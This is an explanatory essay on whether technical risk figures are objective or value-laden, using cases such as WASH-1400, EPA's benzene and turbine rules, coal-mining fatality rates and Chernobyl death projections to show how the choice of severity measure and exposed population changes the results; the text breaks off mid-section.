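# Is risk in technical risk assessment objective or value-laden?

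## What does a technical risk assessment calculate?

Technical risk assessment estimates, in numbers, how much harm a technology, substance or activity may cause. The result is usually a figure such as expected deaths per year. Some scholars treat this figure as a fact about the world, which an analyst can get right or wrong. Others hold that nobody can produce it without first judging which harms matter, whose harms count and how to add them up.

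The question is difficult partly because "risk" and "objective" each have several meanings, and a claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

### Five meanings of "risk"

In everyday speech "risk" refers loosely to a situation in which something bad may happen. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five technical meanings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry that he revised in 2022. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, had already illustrated all five with smoking:

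- An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the risks that smokers face.
- The cause of such an event. Smoking is a major health risk.
- The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50 per cent.
- The statistical expectation value of such an event, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity. The total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have examined.
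- The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Researchers know the probabilities of the various diseases so well that the choice to smoke counts as a "decision under risk", as opposed to a decision under uncertainty.

The dispute over objectivity is mainly about the expectation value, so from here on, unqualified "risk" means that quantity. This is the standard meaning in professional risk analysis, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some analysts accept no other. The technical definitions have had almost no effect on how other people use the word, so an engineer and a neighbour of a chemical plant who disagree about whether the plant is "risky" may be talking about different things.

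### From three questions to one number

Engineers usually assess risk with a framework from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers for each scenario form a "triplet" of scenario, probability and consequence, and Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole list of triplets. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, think the framework is too narrow but still call it the foundation of quantitative risk analysis.

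A hazard is a source of possible harm, while a risk also includes an estimate of how likely and how bad that harm is. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, and crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries a small one. Harm also depends on exposure, which is who encounters the hazard, how much of it and for how long. People who never leave the shore are not exposed to shipwreck, however rough the sea is.

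A risk assessment also needs a severity measure, which is a scale for the consequences. The most common is the number of deaths, but some assessments use years of life lost or money. Some studies of workplace accidents have used lost working days, counting each death or permanent disability as 6,000 days so that analysts could add deaths and injuries together.

With a severity measure in hand, an analyst can collapse the list of triplets into one figure. If p is the probability of an outcome in a given year and s its severity, the risk R is the sum over all the outcomes:

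R = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Suppose a chemical plant can fail in two ways. A tank rupture has a yearly probability of 0.001 and would kill 200 people. A small leak has a yearly probability of 0.1 and would kill one. The rupture contributes 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 and the leak 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the plant's risk is 0.3 expected deaths a year. This figure is a long-run average. In roughly nine years out of ten, nobody dies, but a thousand years of unchanged operation would cause about 300 deaths, about 200 of them probably on a single day.

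The figure of 0.3 is a population risk, the expected number of people harmed in a defined group in a given period. Individual risk is the probability that a specified or typical person is harmed in that period. If 10,000 people live near the plant and are equally exposed, each has a yearly risk of 0.3 ÷ 10,000, or three in 100,000.

Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They preferred a curve that gives the probability of each level of damage or worse. For the imaginary plant, the curve would show a yearly probability of about 0.101 for at least one death and 0.001 for 200. A second plant with a 0.3 chance of one death and no chance of more would have the same expected harm but a very different curve. They also wanted a family of curves to show the analyst's uncertainty about the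 curve, and an extra category on the list for scenarios nobody has thought of yet. Both conventions are still in use. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of a current engineering textbook, presents the product of probability and consequences as an often-used definition and the set of triplets as a more general one.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is much more recent. Hansson traces this usage in risk analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. The commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, started the study in 1972. Tom Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, recounts in the commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that the Atomic Energy Commission then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and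 that its officials wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. No commercial reactor in the United States had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity, so his team could not estimate the probability of a release by counting past accidents. Instead, they calculated it from the probabilities of smaller failures, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree begins with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could cause it. Failure records existed for many of these. The team combined the probabilities of a radioactive release with data on weather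 and on where people lived, about 140,000 combinations in all.

The Reactor Safety Study defined risk as frequency multiplied by magnitude and used car accidents as an example. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, which gives roughly 50,000 deaths a year. Divided among 200 million people, that is an individual risk of 2.5 in 10,000 per year. For reactors, the study estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of operation and expected the most likely melt to kill fewer than one person. It estimated a one in a million chance per year that any of 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many by striking a populated area. The study plotted reactors on the same graphs as air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures, chlorine releases, earthquakes and hurricanes, and concluded that these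 other events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

The graphs showed only deaths that would follow soon after an accident because, the team said, nobody had comparable figures for the delayed effects of fires or dam failures. They did estimate delayed effects elsewhere in the report. A one-in-a-million accident would add about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, in an exposed population of ten million that would normally have 17,000 a year. They kept early deaths, early illnesses, later health effects and property damage in separate columns because they saw no general agreement on the value of a human life. They left the question of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society". Officials later formalized this division between risk assessment, which estimates a risk, and risk management, which decides what to do about it.

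When the study came out, the commission praised it as an "objective and meaningful" estimate. Critics attacked its margins of error, which the summary gave as a factor of five either way on the probabilities of nuclear accidents and a factor of four on the number of deaths. An outside review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis judged these error bounds "greatly understated" in its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. It could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but it found the method sound and urged regulators to use it more.

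In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the summary and saying that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. The study had defenders. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* found the study's average estimate too high, most likely by a factor of 12, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen's team had claimed. But it agreed with the critics that the error bars were too narrow, and put the factor at 13.

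Two months after the commission's retreat, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the danger of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, this rescued the method. The accident is much weaker support for the team's probability estimates, since a single accident can show that a scenario belongs in an assessment without showing how often to expect it.

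### "Objective" and "value-laden"

"Objective" can mean at least three things. In one sense, a claim is objective if it is true or false regardless of anyone's attitudes. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, uses the word this way: whether a house can flood depends on the house and the river, whatever its owner believes or wants.

A claim may also be objective because people can test it against evidence. Parts of WASH-1400 did well by this standard. The team reported that their estimates for whole safety systems closely matched experience wherever measurements existed. But experience provided only a weak test of the core-melt estimate, which was one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, and the estimate implied an expected 0.01 melts over that time. If the true rate had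 been ten times higher, the expected number would have been 0.1 and the most likely outcome would still have been no melts, so the team could not use the record to distinguish between the two rates.

Finally, a result may be objective because it came from an impartial procedure, one that gives the same answer whoever carries it out. This is close to what Kaplan and Garrick had in mind. They held that risk is relative to the observer. Their example was a Los Angeles man who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside. Probability in their sense measures a state of knowledge, so it depends on minds. But they argued that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities, and for that reason they were willing to call their definition of risk "objective". This argument covers only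 the probabilities, so two analysts who accept it could still count different consequences.

A quantity is value-laden if it depends at least partly on a judgement about what is good, bad, fair or important. The term does not mean "biased" or "arbitrary", and a value-laden figure may still be objective in one of the other senses. Money is a human invention, as Gottschalk-Mazouz points out, but the cost of repairing flood damage can still be a fact.

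Such a judgement could enter the calculation at several points. One is the choice of harm. Rasmussen's graphs left out delayed cancers and would have looked different with them. Another is the choice of exposed group. WASH-1400 gives the yearly risk of a fatal fall in the United States in 1967 as 1 in 10,000, but the risk was 7.5 in 10,000 for people aged 65 and over and about 0.3 in 10,000 for everyone younger, so the national average describes neither group. A third is the rule for adding up harms. If probability is simply multiplied by the number of deaths, one death every year and 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years come out equal, although WASH-1400 notes that society generally regards the single catastrophe as worse.

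The last place where values can enter the calculation is the evidential standard, which is how much evidence an analyst demands before accepting a claim and using it. Any standard leaves some inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis because the evidence is incomplete, and a strict standard leads to different mistakes than a lax one. Lewis and colleagues found an example in WASH-1400. The study was meant to be realistic, but they found that regulators' habit of choosing pessimistic estimates when unsure had influenced how it estimated uncertain quantities throughout.

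People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what risk is. On the objectivist view, a risk is a quantity determined by real frequencies and countable losses, and the analyst's job is to find it. Hansson, who considers this view insufficient, calls the model behind it "objectivist expected utility". Those who see risk as a social construction hold that a society's institutions and values determine what counts as a risk and how large it is, leaving no further quantity for the analyst to discover. Troxell and colleagues hold a form of the mixed view, on which hazards are real and have causal powers, but people turn them into a risk figure by making choices that the hazards do not determine.

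## Which consequences count as harm?

The formula for risk multiplies each probability by a severity, so an analyst can't calculate risk until someone chooses a severity measure. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that hazard A kills 10 people a year who would each have lived another 10 years, and hazard B kills 4 people a year who would each have lived another 60. Hazard A ranks higher by number of deaths, but hazard B ranks higher by years of life lost (240 a year, compared with 100 for hazard A).

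| Severity measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | Worse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 10 | 4 | A |
| Life-years lost | 100 | 240 | B |
| Life-years lost, discounted at 3 per cent | 85 | 111 | B |
| Life-years lost, discounted at 7 per cent | 70 | 56 | A |

A is worse if we count deaths, but B is worse if we count life-years. The last two rows apply discounting, which gives a future year of life a fixed percentage less weight for each year of delay. US regulators often discount costs at these two rates. At 7 per cent, the later decades of a young victim's life count for so little that A becomes the worse hazard again.

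All four rows describe the same deaths. Counting deaths gives every victim the same weight, while counting undiscounted life-years gives each of B's victims six times the weight of each of A's. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff observed in *Risk: A Guide to Controversy* (1989), written for a committee of the US National Research Council, that measuring lost life expectancy means placing particular worth on the lives of the young.

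### Defining risk as a political act

*Defining Risk* (Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, 1984) argues that people can't manage a risk well without an explicit definition that they accept. It also argues that writing the definition is a political act, because it expresses the definers' values about how much each possible bad consequence matters. The paper sets out a framework for making these choices systematically and applies it to six competing energy technologies. Which technologies ranked as riskier depended on the definition.

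A weighted index shows how this can happen. The analyst scores each technology on each kind of harm, multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. Imagine that, for the same amount of electricity, technology X causes 3 deaths and 100 serious illnesses, and technology Y causes 2 deaths and 400 serious illnesses. If a death has a weight of 1 and an illness a weight of w, then:

Risk of X = 3 + 100w

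Risk of Y = 2 + 400w

X and Y are equally risky when w is 1/300, meaning that an illness is one three-hundredth as bad as a death. X is riskier if w is lower, and Y is riskier if w is higher. An analyst who counts only deaths is still making a judgment about illness, because leaving it out has the same effect as setting w to zero.

Fischhoff noted in 1989 that an index of only one kind of harm tends to favour technologies that cause many kinds. He also thought that analysts often choose which harms to include without realising it, because they follow the custom of their discipline or count only what falls within their agency's jurisdiction. Deciding where a technology's boundaries lie raises the same problem. Much of the bitterness in the early debates over energy risks was about whether a power source's risks should include those of the back-up supply it needs.

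Fischhoff, Watson and Hope still supported measuring risk, but they held that the right definition can change with the decision-maker, the technologies and the decision at hand. A ministry choosing between power stations and a union negotiating over mine safety could therefore use different definitions without either being wrong.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

In 1987, two men looking for scrap metal in Brazil pried open a capsule containing 100 grams of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 cases of contamination needed medical treatment. By that count the accident was a local tragedy, but the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* adds that the clean-up cost $20 million and that the wholesale value of farm products from the whole state fell by half. Sales of manufactured goods also fell, although nobody could plausibly have thought them contaminated.

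It is not obvious whether those lost sales should count as part of the risk of caesium, since they resulted from buyers' largely mistaken fear. Fischhoff raised the same difficulty about what he called concern. People who live near a hazardous plant may worry for years even if it never has an accident, and the stress can damage their health and their marriages. If analysts count all the worry people feel, they penalize some technologies for unjustified fears, but if they count only the worry that well-informed people would feel, they leave out stress that real people suffer. Fischhoff added that these effects could be intolerably large in total and still escape detection, because they are spread thinly, as a few more divorces or slightly worse heart disease.

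Assessors who count ecological damage must also choose whether to measure harm to individual animals, a local population, a species or an ecosystem. An oil spill might kill thousands of seabirds but leave the population unchanged a few years later, so how serious it is depends on that choice. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* (2018) raises the further question of whether harm to human health and harm to the environment are comparable at all.

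Loss of rights fits the formula least well. Opponents of adding fluoride to public water have argued partly about bone fractures and kidney disease, which better studies could settle. They have also objected that fluoridation takes away each person's choice about what to consume, and this objection would remain even if the health risk were zero. An analyst could give the lost choice a severity score, but then a large enough reduction in tooth decay would outweigh it. People who claim a right usually deny that benefits to others can cancel it, however large.

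Agencies narrow the list of consequences they consider for reasons such as a limited legal mandate, a small budget or political pressure. They usually justify this by assuming that a decision that protects people from the worst outcomes, such as cancer, will also protect them from the rest. But a limit that prevents cancer may not be low enough to protect fish, and the National Academies found the assumption more doubtful as the list extends to immune disorders, anxiety, ecological damage and social effects.

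### One scale for everything

To combine several kinds of harm into one number, an analyst has to convert them into a common unit. Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, with each year of illness multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

Suppose a hazard C kills nobody but makes 2,000 people ill for a year. With a weight of 0.04, it causes 80 DALYs and is less serious than hazard A, which causes 100. With a weight of 0.06, it causes 120 and is more serious than A, and with a weight above 0.12 it is also more serious than B. Medical records can show how many people are ill and for how long, but the weight has to come from somebody's opinion of how bad the illness is. Researchers who survey people to find out must first decide whether to ask patients,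 doctors or the general public.

The other common unit is money. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it in November 2024 when proposing stricter limits on nitrogen oxides from new combustion turbines, the gas-burning engines that power many generators and pipelines. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, both of which damage the lungs. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) estimated how many illnesses and early deaths the limits would prevent, put a dollar value on each and added them up. Preventing deaths made up 95 per cent of the value of reducing ozone and 98 per cent of the value of reducing particles.

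EPA valued each avoided death at $12.8 million, the average "value of a statistical life" from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $128 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $12.8 million to prevent one expected death.

Such a price involves at least three judgements. First, it gives every death the same value, so hazard A costs $128 million a year and hazard B $51 million, and the dollar ranking repeats the ranking by deaths. A fixed price per year of life would instead repeat the ranking by life-years. Second, it measures harm by people's willingness to pay. Richer people will pay more, and EPA raised its estimates as average incomes grew, but it did not value a rich person's death above a poor person's. Third, it puts deaths on the same scale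 as the cost of preventing them, so a large enough saving can outweigh a death.

Even this broad scale omitted some harms. EPA valued hospital admissions at the cost of treatment, which it acknowledged generally leaves out pain and suffering. It counted an effect only if it judged the causal link established or likely, and it gave no figure for diabetes, dementia or low birth weight.

### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

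The final turbine rule appeared on January 15, 2026, and took effect on March 16, according to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a later notice correcting technical errors in the rule. The rule was much weaker than the proposal. The 2024 document had valued the proposal's health benefits up to 2032 at $200 million or $670 million, depending on which epidemiological studies EPA relied on. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives no dollar value for health benefits. It describes asthma, hospital admissions and early deaths in words, reports emissions in tons and puts compliance costs and fuel savings in dollars. Counting only those costs and savings, the rule saves between $34 million and $87 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

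EPA said it would stop monetizing the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it had enough confidence in the modelling. It said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected especially to using a national average value per ton of pollution, since a ton does more damage near a city than in a desert.

The complaint about averages is partly justified. In 2024 EPA had no time to model air quality for the turbines, so it used values per ton from industrial boilers. But EPA described its estimates as considerably uncertain, gave two figures for each year and repeated the calculation with values from two other industries, which widened the range to between $150 million and $750 million. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg that the agency could still report a range (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value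 of human health benefits*).

EPA's cost estimates were also quite uncertain, but it still gave them in dollars. It had no data on the cost of the controls that smaller turbines would probably use, so it used the cost of a more expensive technology and said the result was likely too high. It assumed that companies would build two to four large high-efficiency turbines every five years, and most of the rule's savings depend on that assumption. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, disputes the agency's reasons and objects that the analysis looks only at costs to industry.

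In the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026), a spokeswoman replied that declining to put a price on a health effect is not the same as declining to value it. That is logically correct. The *Reactor Safety Study* also deliberately put no price on deaths, and it kept different harms in separate columns. But its columns contained numbers, while EPA's health column now contains only descriptions. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the law professor Richard Revesz says that benefits without a concrete dollar amount are easier to ignore when the costs have one.

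One provision of the rule looks beneficial or harmful depending on whether the analyst puts a price on the harm and how long they count it. The provision loosens the limit for large high-efficiency turbines that run less than half the time. Assuming two such turbines every five years, EPA estimated a net saving of $53 million and an extra 282 tons of nitrogen oxides a year by 2032. It counted fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life but reported emissions only up to 2032. As a rough calculation, if the turbines kept emitting at the same rate for 30 years and each ton did about $25,000 of harm, the lower of the 2024 values, the damage would be roughly $120 million at the same discount rate, more than twice the saving. This doesn't mean the whole rule does net harm, because by 2032 its stricter limits on other turbines more than offset these emissions.

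EPA is also considering whether to treat pollution below the national air quality standards separately from pollution above them. In 2024 it counted harm at all levels, because studies had found no concentration below which particles were clearly safe. The agency's head sets the standards at the level he or she judges sufficient to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". If EPA stopped counting harm below the standards, that earlier judgement about how much safety is adequate would determine which deaths were counted in later calculations.

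### Facts once the unit is named

An objectivist can accept nearly all of this. "Hazard A kills more people" and "hazard B destroys more years of life" are both true, and anyone can check them against death records. Even a dollar value can be a fact about what people pay to be safer. On this view, choosing between deaths and life-years is no more troubling than choosing between metres and feet, and disputes arise only because people forget to say which unit they are using.

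Unlike a change in the unit of length, a change in the unit of harm can reverse a ranking. A table that is longer than another in metres is also longer in feet, but one hazard can cause more deaths while another causes the loss of more life-years. Naming the unit makes each count clear, but it doesn't show which count should guide a regulator who can remove only one of the hazards. A later section considers whether analysts could keep the calculation free of values by leaving that choice to someone else.

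Some units also contain a value judgement. A DALY total is only as factual as the weights it gives to illnesses, and a survey can show what weights people give but not whether a regulator ought to use them. The simplest count in the turbine analyses, tons of nitrogen oxides, involves no opinion about the worth of a life or the badness of asthma, but for the same reason it does not yet measure harm. Someone who knows that a turbine will emit another 100 tons still has to find out who will breathe the resulting pollution and decide which of their illnesses to count.

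## Whose exposure is measured, and per what?

Even if everyone agrees to count only deaths, an analyst comparing two years or two industries still has to divide the deaths by something, such as the number of people, hours of work or tons of output. That choice can determine whether an activity seems to be getting safer or more dangerous.

### Per ton or per miner

Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, take an example from a 1982 book by Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much less dangerous if we count accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous if we count them per employee.

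The US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970. The rate therefore rose by 35 per cent, from 1.33 to 1.80 deaths per 1,000 miners. Single years are erratic, however, and comparing 1951 with 1971 gives a fall from 1.78 to 1.27. Three-year averages around 1950 and 1970 give a rise from 1.43 to 1.53, which better fits the description "slightly".

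American mines produced 609.8 million tons of coal in 1970 (Moyer, 1973, *IC 8613 Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1970*), with 0.43 deaths per million tons. There were 643 deaths in 1950, so the mines would have needed to produce about 1.5 billion tons that year to match the 1970 rate, and they produced far less.

Both trends can be real because deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner. The number of miners fell by 70 per cent in those 20 years, and those who remained each produced far more coal, so deaths per ton could fall even though each miner's job had become a little more dangerous.

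Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that deaths per ton matter more from a national point of view, since the country needs a certain amount of coal, and that deaths per employee may matter more to a labour leader. A miner can't learn from deaths per ton how likely he is to be killed, and deaths per employee leave out the roughly 340,000 jobs that no longer put anyone in danger.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. A US government circular, *IC 7485 Safety in the Mining Industry*, reported that American coal mines had two, three or more times as many accidents as similar European mines for the same exposure, but produced four to five times as much coal per man-day as at least some of those European mines. If American mines had three times the accident rate and four times the output per man-day, they had a quarter fewer accidents per ton.

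A denominator can keep the same name while the group it counts changes. MSHA's employee counts have included office workers since 1973, which lowers the death rate per employee without making any mine safer.

### The most exposed person and the total

In the coal example, the average miner's individual risk rose while the population risk fell. Regulators face a similar conflict when they must choose between protecting the person in most danger and preventing the most cases.

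A hypothetical factory exposes a village of 70 people to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 each, and a city of 7 million to a risk of 2 in a million each. The regulator can afford only one of two filters. One would cut the villagers' risk to 1 in 10,000, and the other would cut the city residents' risk to 1 in a million.

| Choice | Highest individual risk | Expected cancers over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
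| No filter | 1 in 1,000 | 14.07 |
| Village filter | 1 in 10,000 | 14.01 |
| City filter | 1 in 1,000 | 7.07 |

A rule that protects the most exposed person favours the village filter, and a rule that minimizes total cases favours the city filter. The probabilities and the number of people are the same under both rules.

EPA had to choose between such rules for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1987 a federal court told the agency to decide first, without considering cost, what level of risk from a hazardous air pollutant was "acceptable". The agency then had to set a limit with an "ample margin of safety", and could consider cost in doing so. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988) invited comments on four ways of deciding what was acceptable. One was to weigh all the evidence case by case. The other three set fixed limits: one cancer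 case a year for each category of source, a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, or a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million for that person.

The next table applies the three numerical limits to estimates from EPA's final rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989). Coke by-product plants recover chemicals given off when coal is turned into coke for steelmaking. Ethylbenzene and styrene are used to make plastics.

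| Source of benzene | Highest individual risk | Cases per year | Limit of 1 case a year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke by-product plants, before the rule | 7 in 1,000 | about 2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | 0.2 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Ethylbenzene and styrene vents | 2 in 100,000 | 0.003 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

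The three limits give the same result only for the coke plants. Even the ethylbenzene and styrene vents, which EPA expected to cause one cancer in about 300 years, exceed the strictest limit.

The 1988 notice gave arguments for each measure. Supporters of the individual limit said that nobody should be at high risk, and that it is unfair for the risk a person must accept to depend on how many others share it. Supporters of counting cases said that the total is the proper measure of the effect on public health. EPA suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 might be acceptable if one person faced it but not if 1,000 people did. Supporters of the individual limit considered this kind of distinction unfair.

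In its final rule, EPA combined the approaches. It would normally accept a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and it aimed to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. It would also consider the total number of cases, how the risk was distributed and how good the evidence was. It kept the existing standard for equipment leaks because it thought its risk estimate of 6 in 10,000 was substantially too high.

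The distribution of risk from the coke plants shows why the agency wanted more than one measure. With the new controls, about 100 people would still face a risk between 1 and 2 in 10,000, and EPA expected one cancer among them every 5,000 years. It expected one cancer every 25 years among the 70 million people whose individual risk was below 1 in a million. These 70 million people, whom the agency regarded as very well protected, accounted for about four-fifths of the expected cases.

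EPA also rejected a stricter control on benzene storage tanks. The control would have cost about $1.3 million a year and prevented one cancer case per century, or $130 million per case, without reducing the highest individual risk. The choice between measuring the highest individual risk and measuring total cases therefore made little difference here.

Another weakness of a limit on total cases is that its effect depends on how regulators group the sources. As EPA noted in 1988, one leaking pipe may pose a tiny risk while all the pipes in an industry together pose a large one. An industry that causes 1.2 cases a year would fail a limit of one case, but if regulators divided it into two equal categories, both would pass. Someone who lives near several kinds of plant could also face a high combined risk even if each plant met its own limit. EPA said it would take such overlaps into account.

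### Where the count stops

For ethylbenzene and styrene plants, EPA modelled pollution out to 20 kilometres and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the people in that area had a risk below 1 in a million. It expected the share to be at least 99 per cent if it extended the model to 50 kilometres. The larger area includes more people who live far from the plants, so the percentage rises even though no one's exposure has changed.

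Projections of deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident in Soviet Ukraine show how much the choice of population can matter. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018), a briefing on research first published in 2006, compares projections for three populations, each including the one before it. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv). An average European receives about 20 mSv from natural sources in 20 years. The last column shows projected deaths divided by the number of people.

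| People counted | Number | Average dose | Projected cancer deaths | Average individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 4,000 | 1 in 150 |
| These people and residents of other contaminated areas in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | 6 million | 14 mSv | 9,000 | 1 in 670 |
| Europe | 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 | 1 in 36,000 |

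As the boundary widens, the number of deaths quadruples and the average individual risk falls by a factor of more than 200. Someone could use the same row of the table to make the accident sound serious, by quoting the number of deaths in Europe, or minor, by quoting the average European's risk.

The European projection has a 95 per cent uncertainty interval of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths. The comparison gives no interval for the two smaller totals, which come from a 1996 study. The European figure covers deaths up to 2065, while the 1996 totals cover the lifetimes of the people exposed. "Europe" here means 40 countries. It excludes Turkey and the Caucasus and includes only the four most contaminated regions of Russia.

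All three totals are predictions from models, because nobody can count these deaths directly. The researchers applied risk estimates from other irradiated populations, especially the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For the European total, they also assumed that the population's make-up and underlying cancer rates would stay constant, and that even the smallest dose adds some risk. This last assumption is disputed, and a later section examines it. They expected radiation from the accident to cause about 0.01 per cent of Europe's cancer deaths, too few to show up in national statistics.

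The smallest estimate of Chernobyl's total death toll became the best known. WHO's press release *Chernobyl* (2005), issued with other United Nations bodies, begins by saying that "a total of up to 4000 people" could eventually die, and explains only further down that the estimate covers about 600,000 highly exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis, who led the 1996 study behind the number, says in Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation* that it "was never meant to make the headlines". The Week's *The Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 40 years on* (2026) still gives 4,000 as the total expected deaths, without saying which people it covers. TSN's *40 лет спустя после Чернобыля* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing the Daily Mail, quotes the Chernobyl researcher Jim Smith's estimate that the overall toll could reach 15,000 to 25,000.

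An objectivist can say that the three projections don't contradict one another, and that the mistake was to call the smallest one a total. That is a fair criticism of the press release. It is also reasonable to give the small figure separately, because those people received the highest doses, so the estimate for them depends less on the effects of very low doses. But an analyst who calls that figure the death toll leaves out any deaths outside the boundary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* cites estimates of collective dose, the sum of all individual doses: 156,000 person-sieverts in the Soviet Union and 163,000 in the rest of Europe. If harm is proportional to dose, a count that ended at the Soviet border would miss about half the harm.

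### The reference person

To estimate individual risk, an assessor has to describe the individual. For benzene, EPA assumed a person who lived where the air was most polluted and breathed it 24 hours a day for 70 years. Almost nobody lives like this, and EPA described the result as an upper bound that the true risk was unlikely to exceed.

EPA used census data on where people lived, so it left out workers and students who came into the area during the day and sometimes outnumbered the residents. It also ignored future population growth. The agency warned that its method overestimated the exposure of residents who moved away or spent much of the day elsewhere, but could underestimate how many people were exposed for part of their lives.

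Assessors must also make assumptions about the imagined person's health, age and sex. Estimates of how strongly a chemical causes cancer in humans often come from studies of workers, who are generally healthier than other people and, as EPA pointed out, differ from the general population in age and usually in sex. A calculation based on an extreme exposure can therefore still underestimate the risk to unusually sensitive people, such as children or the sick.

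The thyroid doses from Chernobyl show how poorly an adult reference person can represent children. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and the same amount gives a larger dose to a smaller gland. In the Gomel region of Belarus, Cardis and colleagues report average thyroid doses of 630 mSv for young children and 150 mSv for adults. In Russia's Bryansk region the figures were 180 and 25 mSv. An assessor who used the adult dose for everyone would have underestimated young children's doses by a factor of about four in Gomel and seven in Bryansk.

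Two agencies can also use "individual risk" to mean the risk to different people. EPA's benzene figure is for the most exposed resident, but drinking water assessments sometimes use the average consumer, on the assumption that the water is equally contaminated everywhere. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is much stricter when it applies to the most exposed person than to the average one.

### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

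Even a perfectly accurate estimate of individual risk would not show why the person is exposed or what they get in return. *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) distinguishes three parties to a decision about risk: those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who make the decision. One person can have more than one role. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) develops the model into a method for first identifying who has which roles and then checking for ethically problematic combinations.

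Mines with the same number of expected deaths per year could differ in who faces the danger, who benefits and who decides. An owner who works underground alongside his employees does all three. An owner who lives in another city benefits and decides while others face the danger. The miners benefit through their wages but may have little say over safety, and a family living next to the mine may have neither wages nor a say.

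For each party, a total hides something different:

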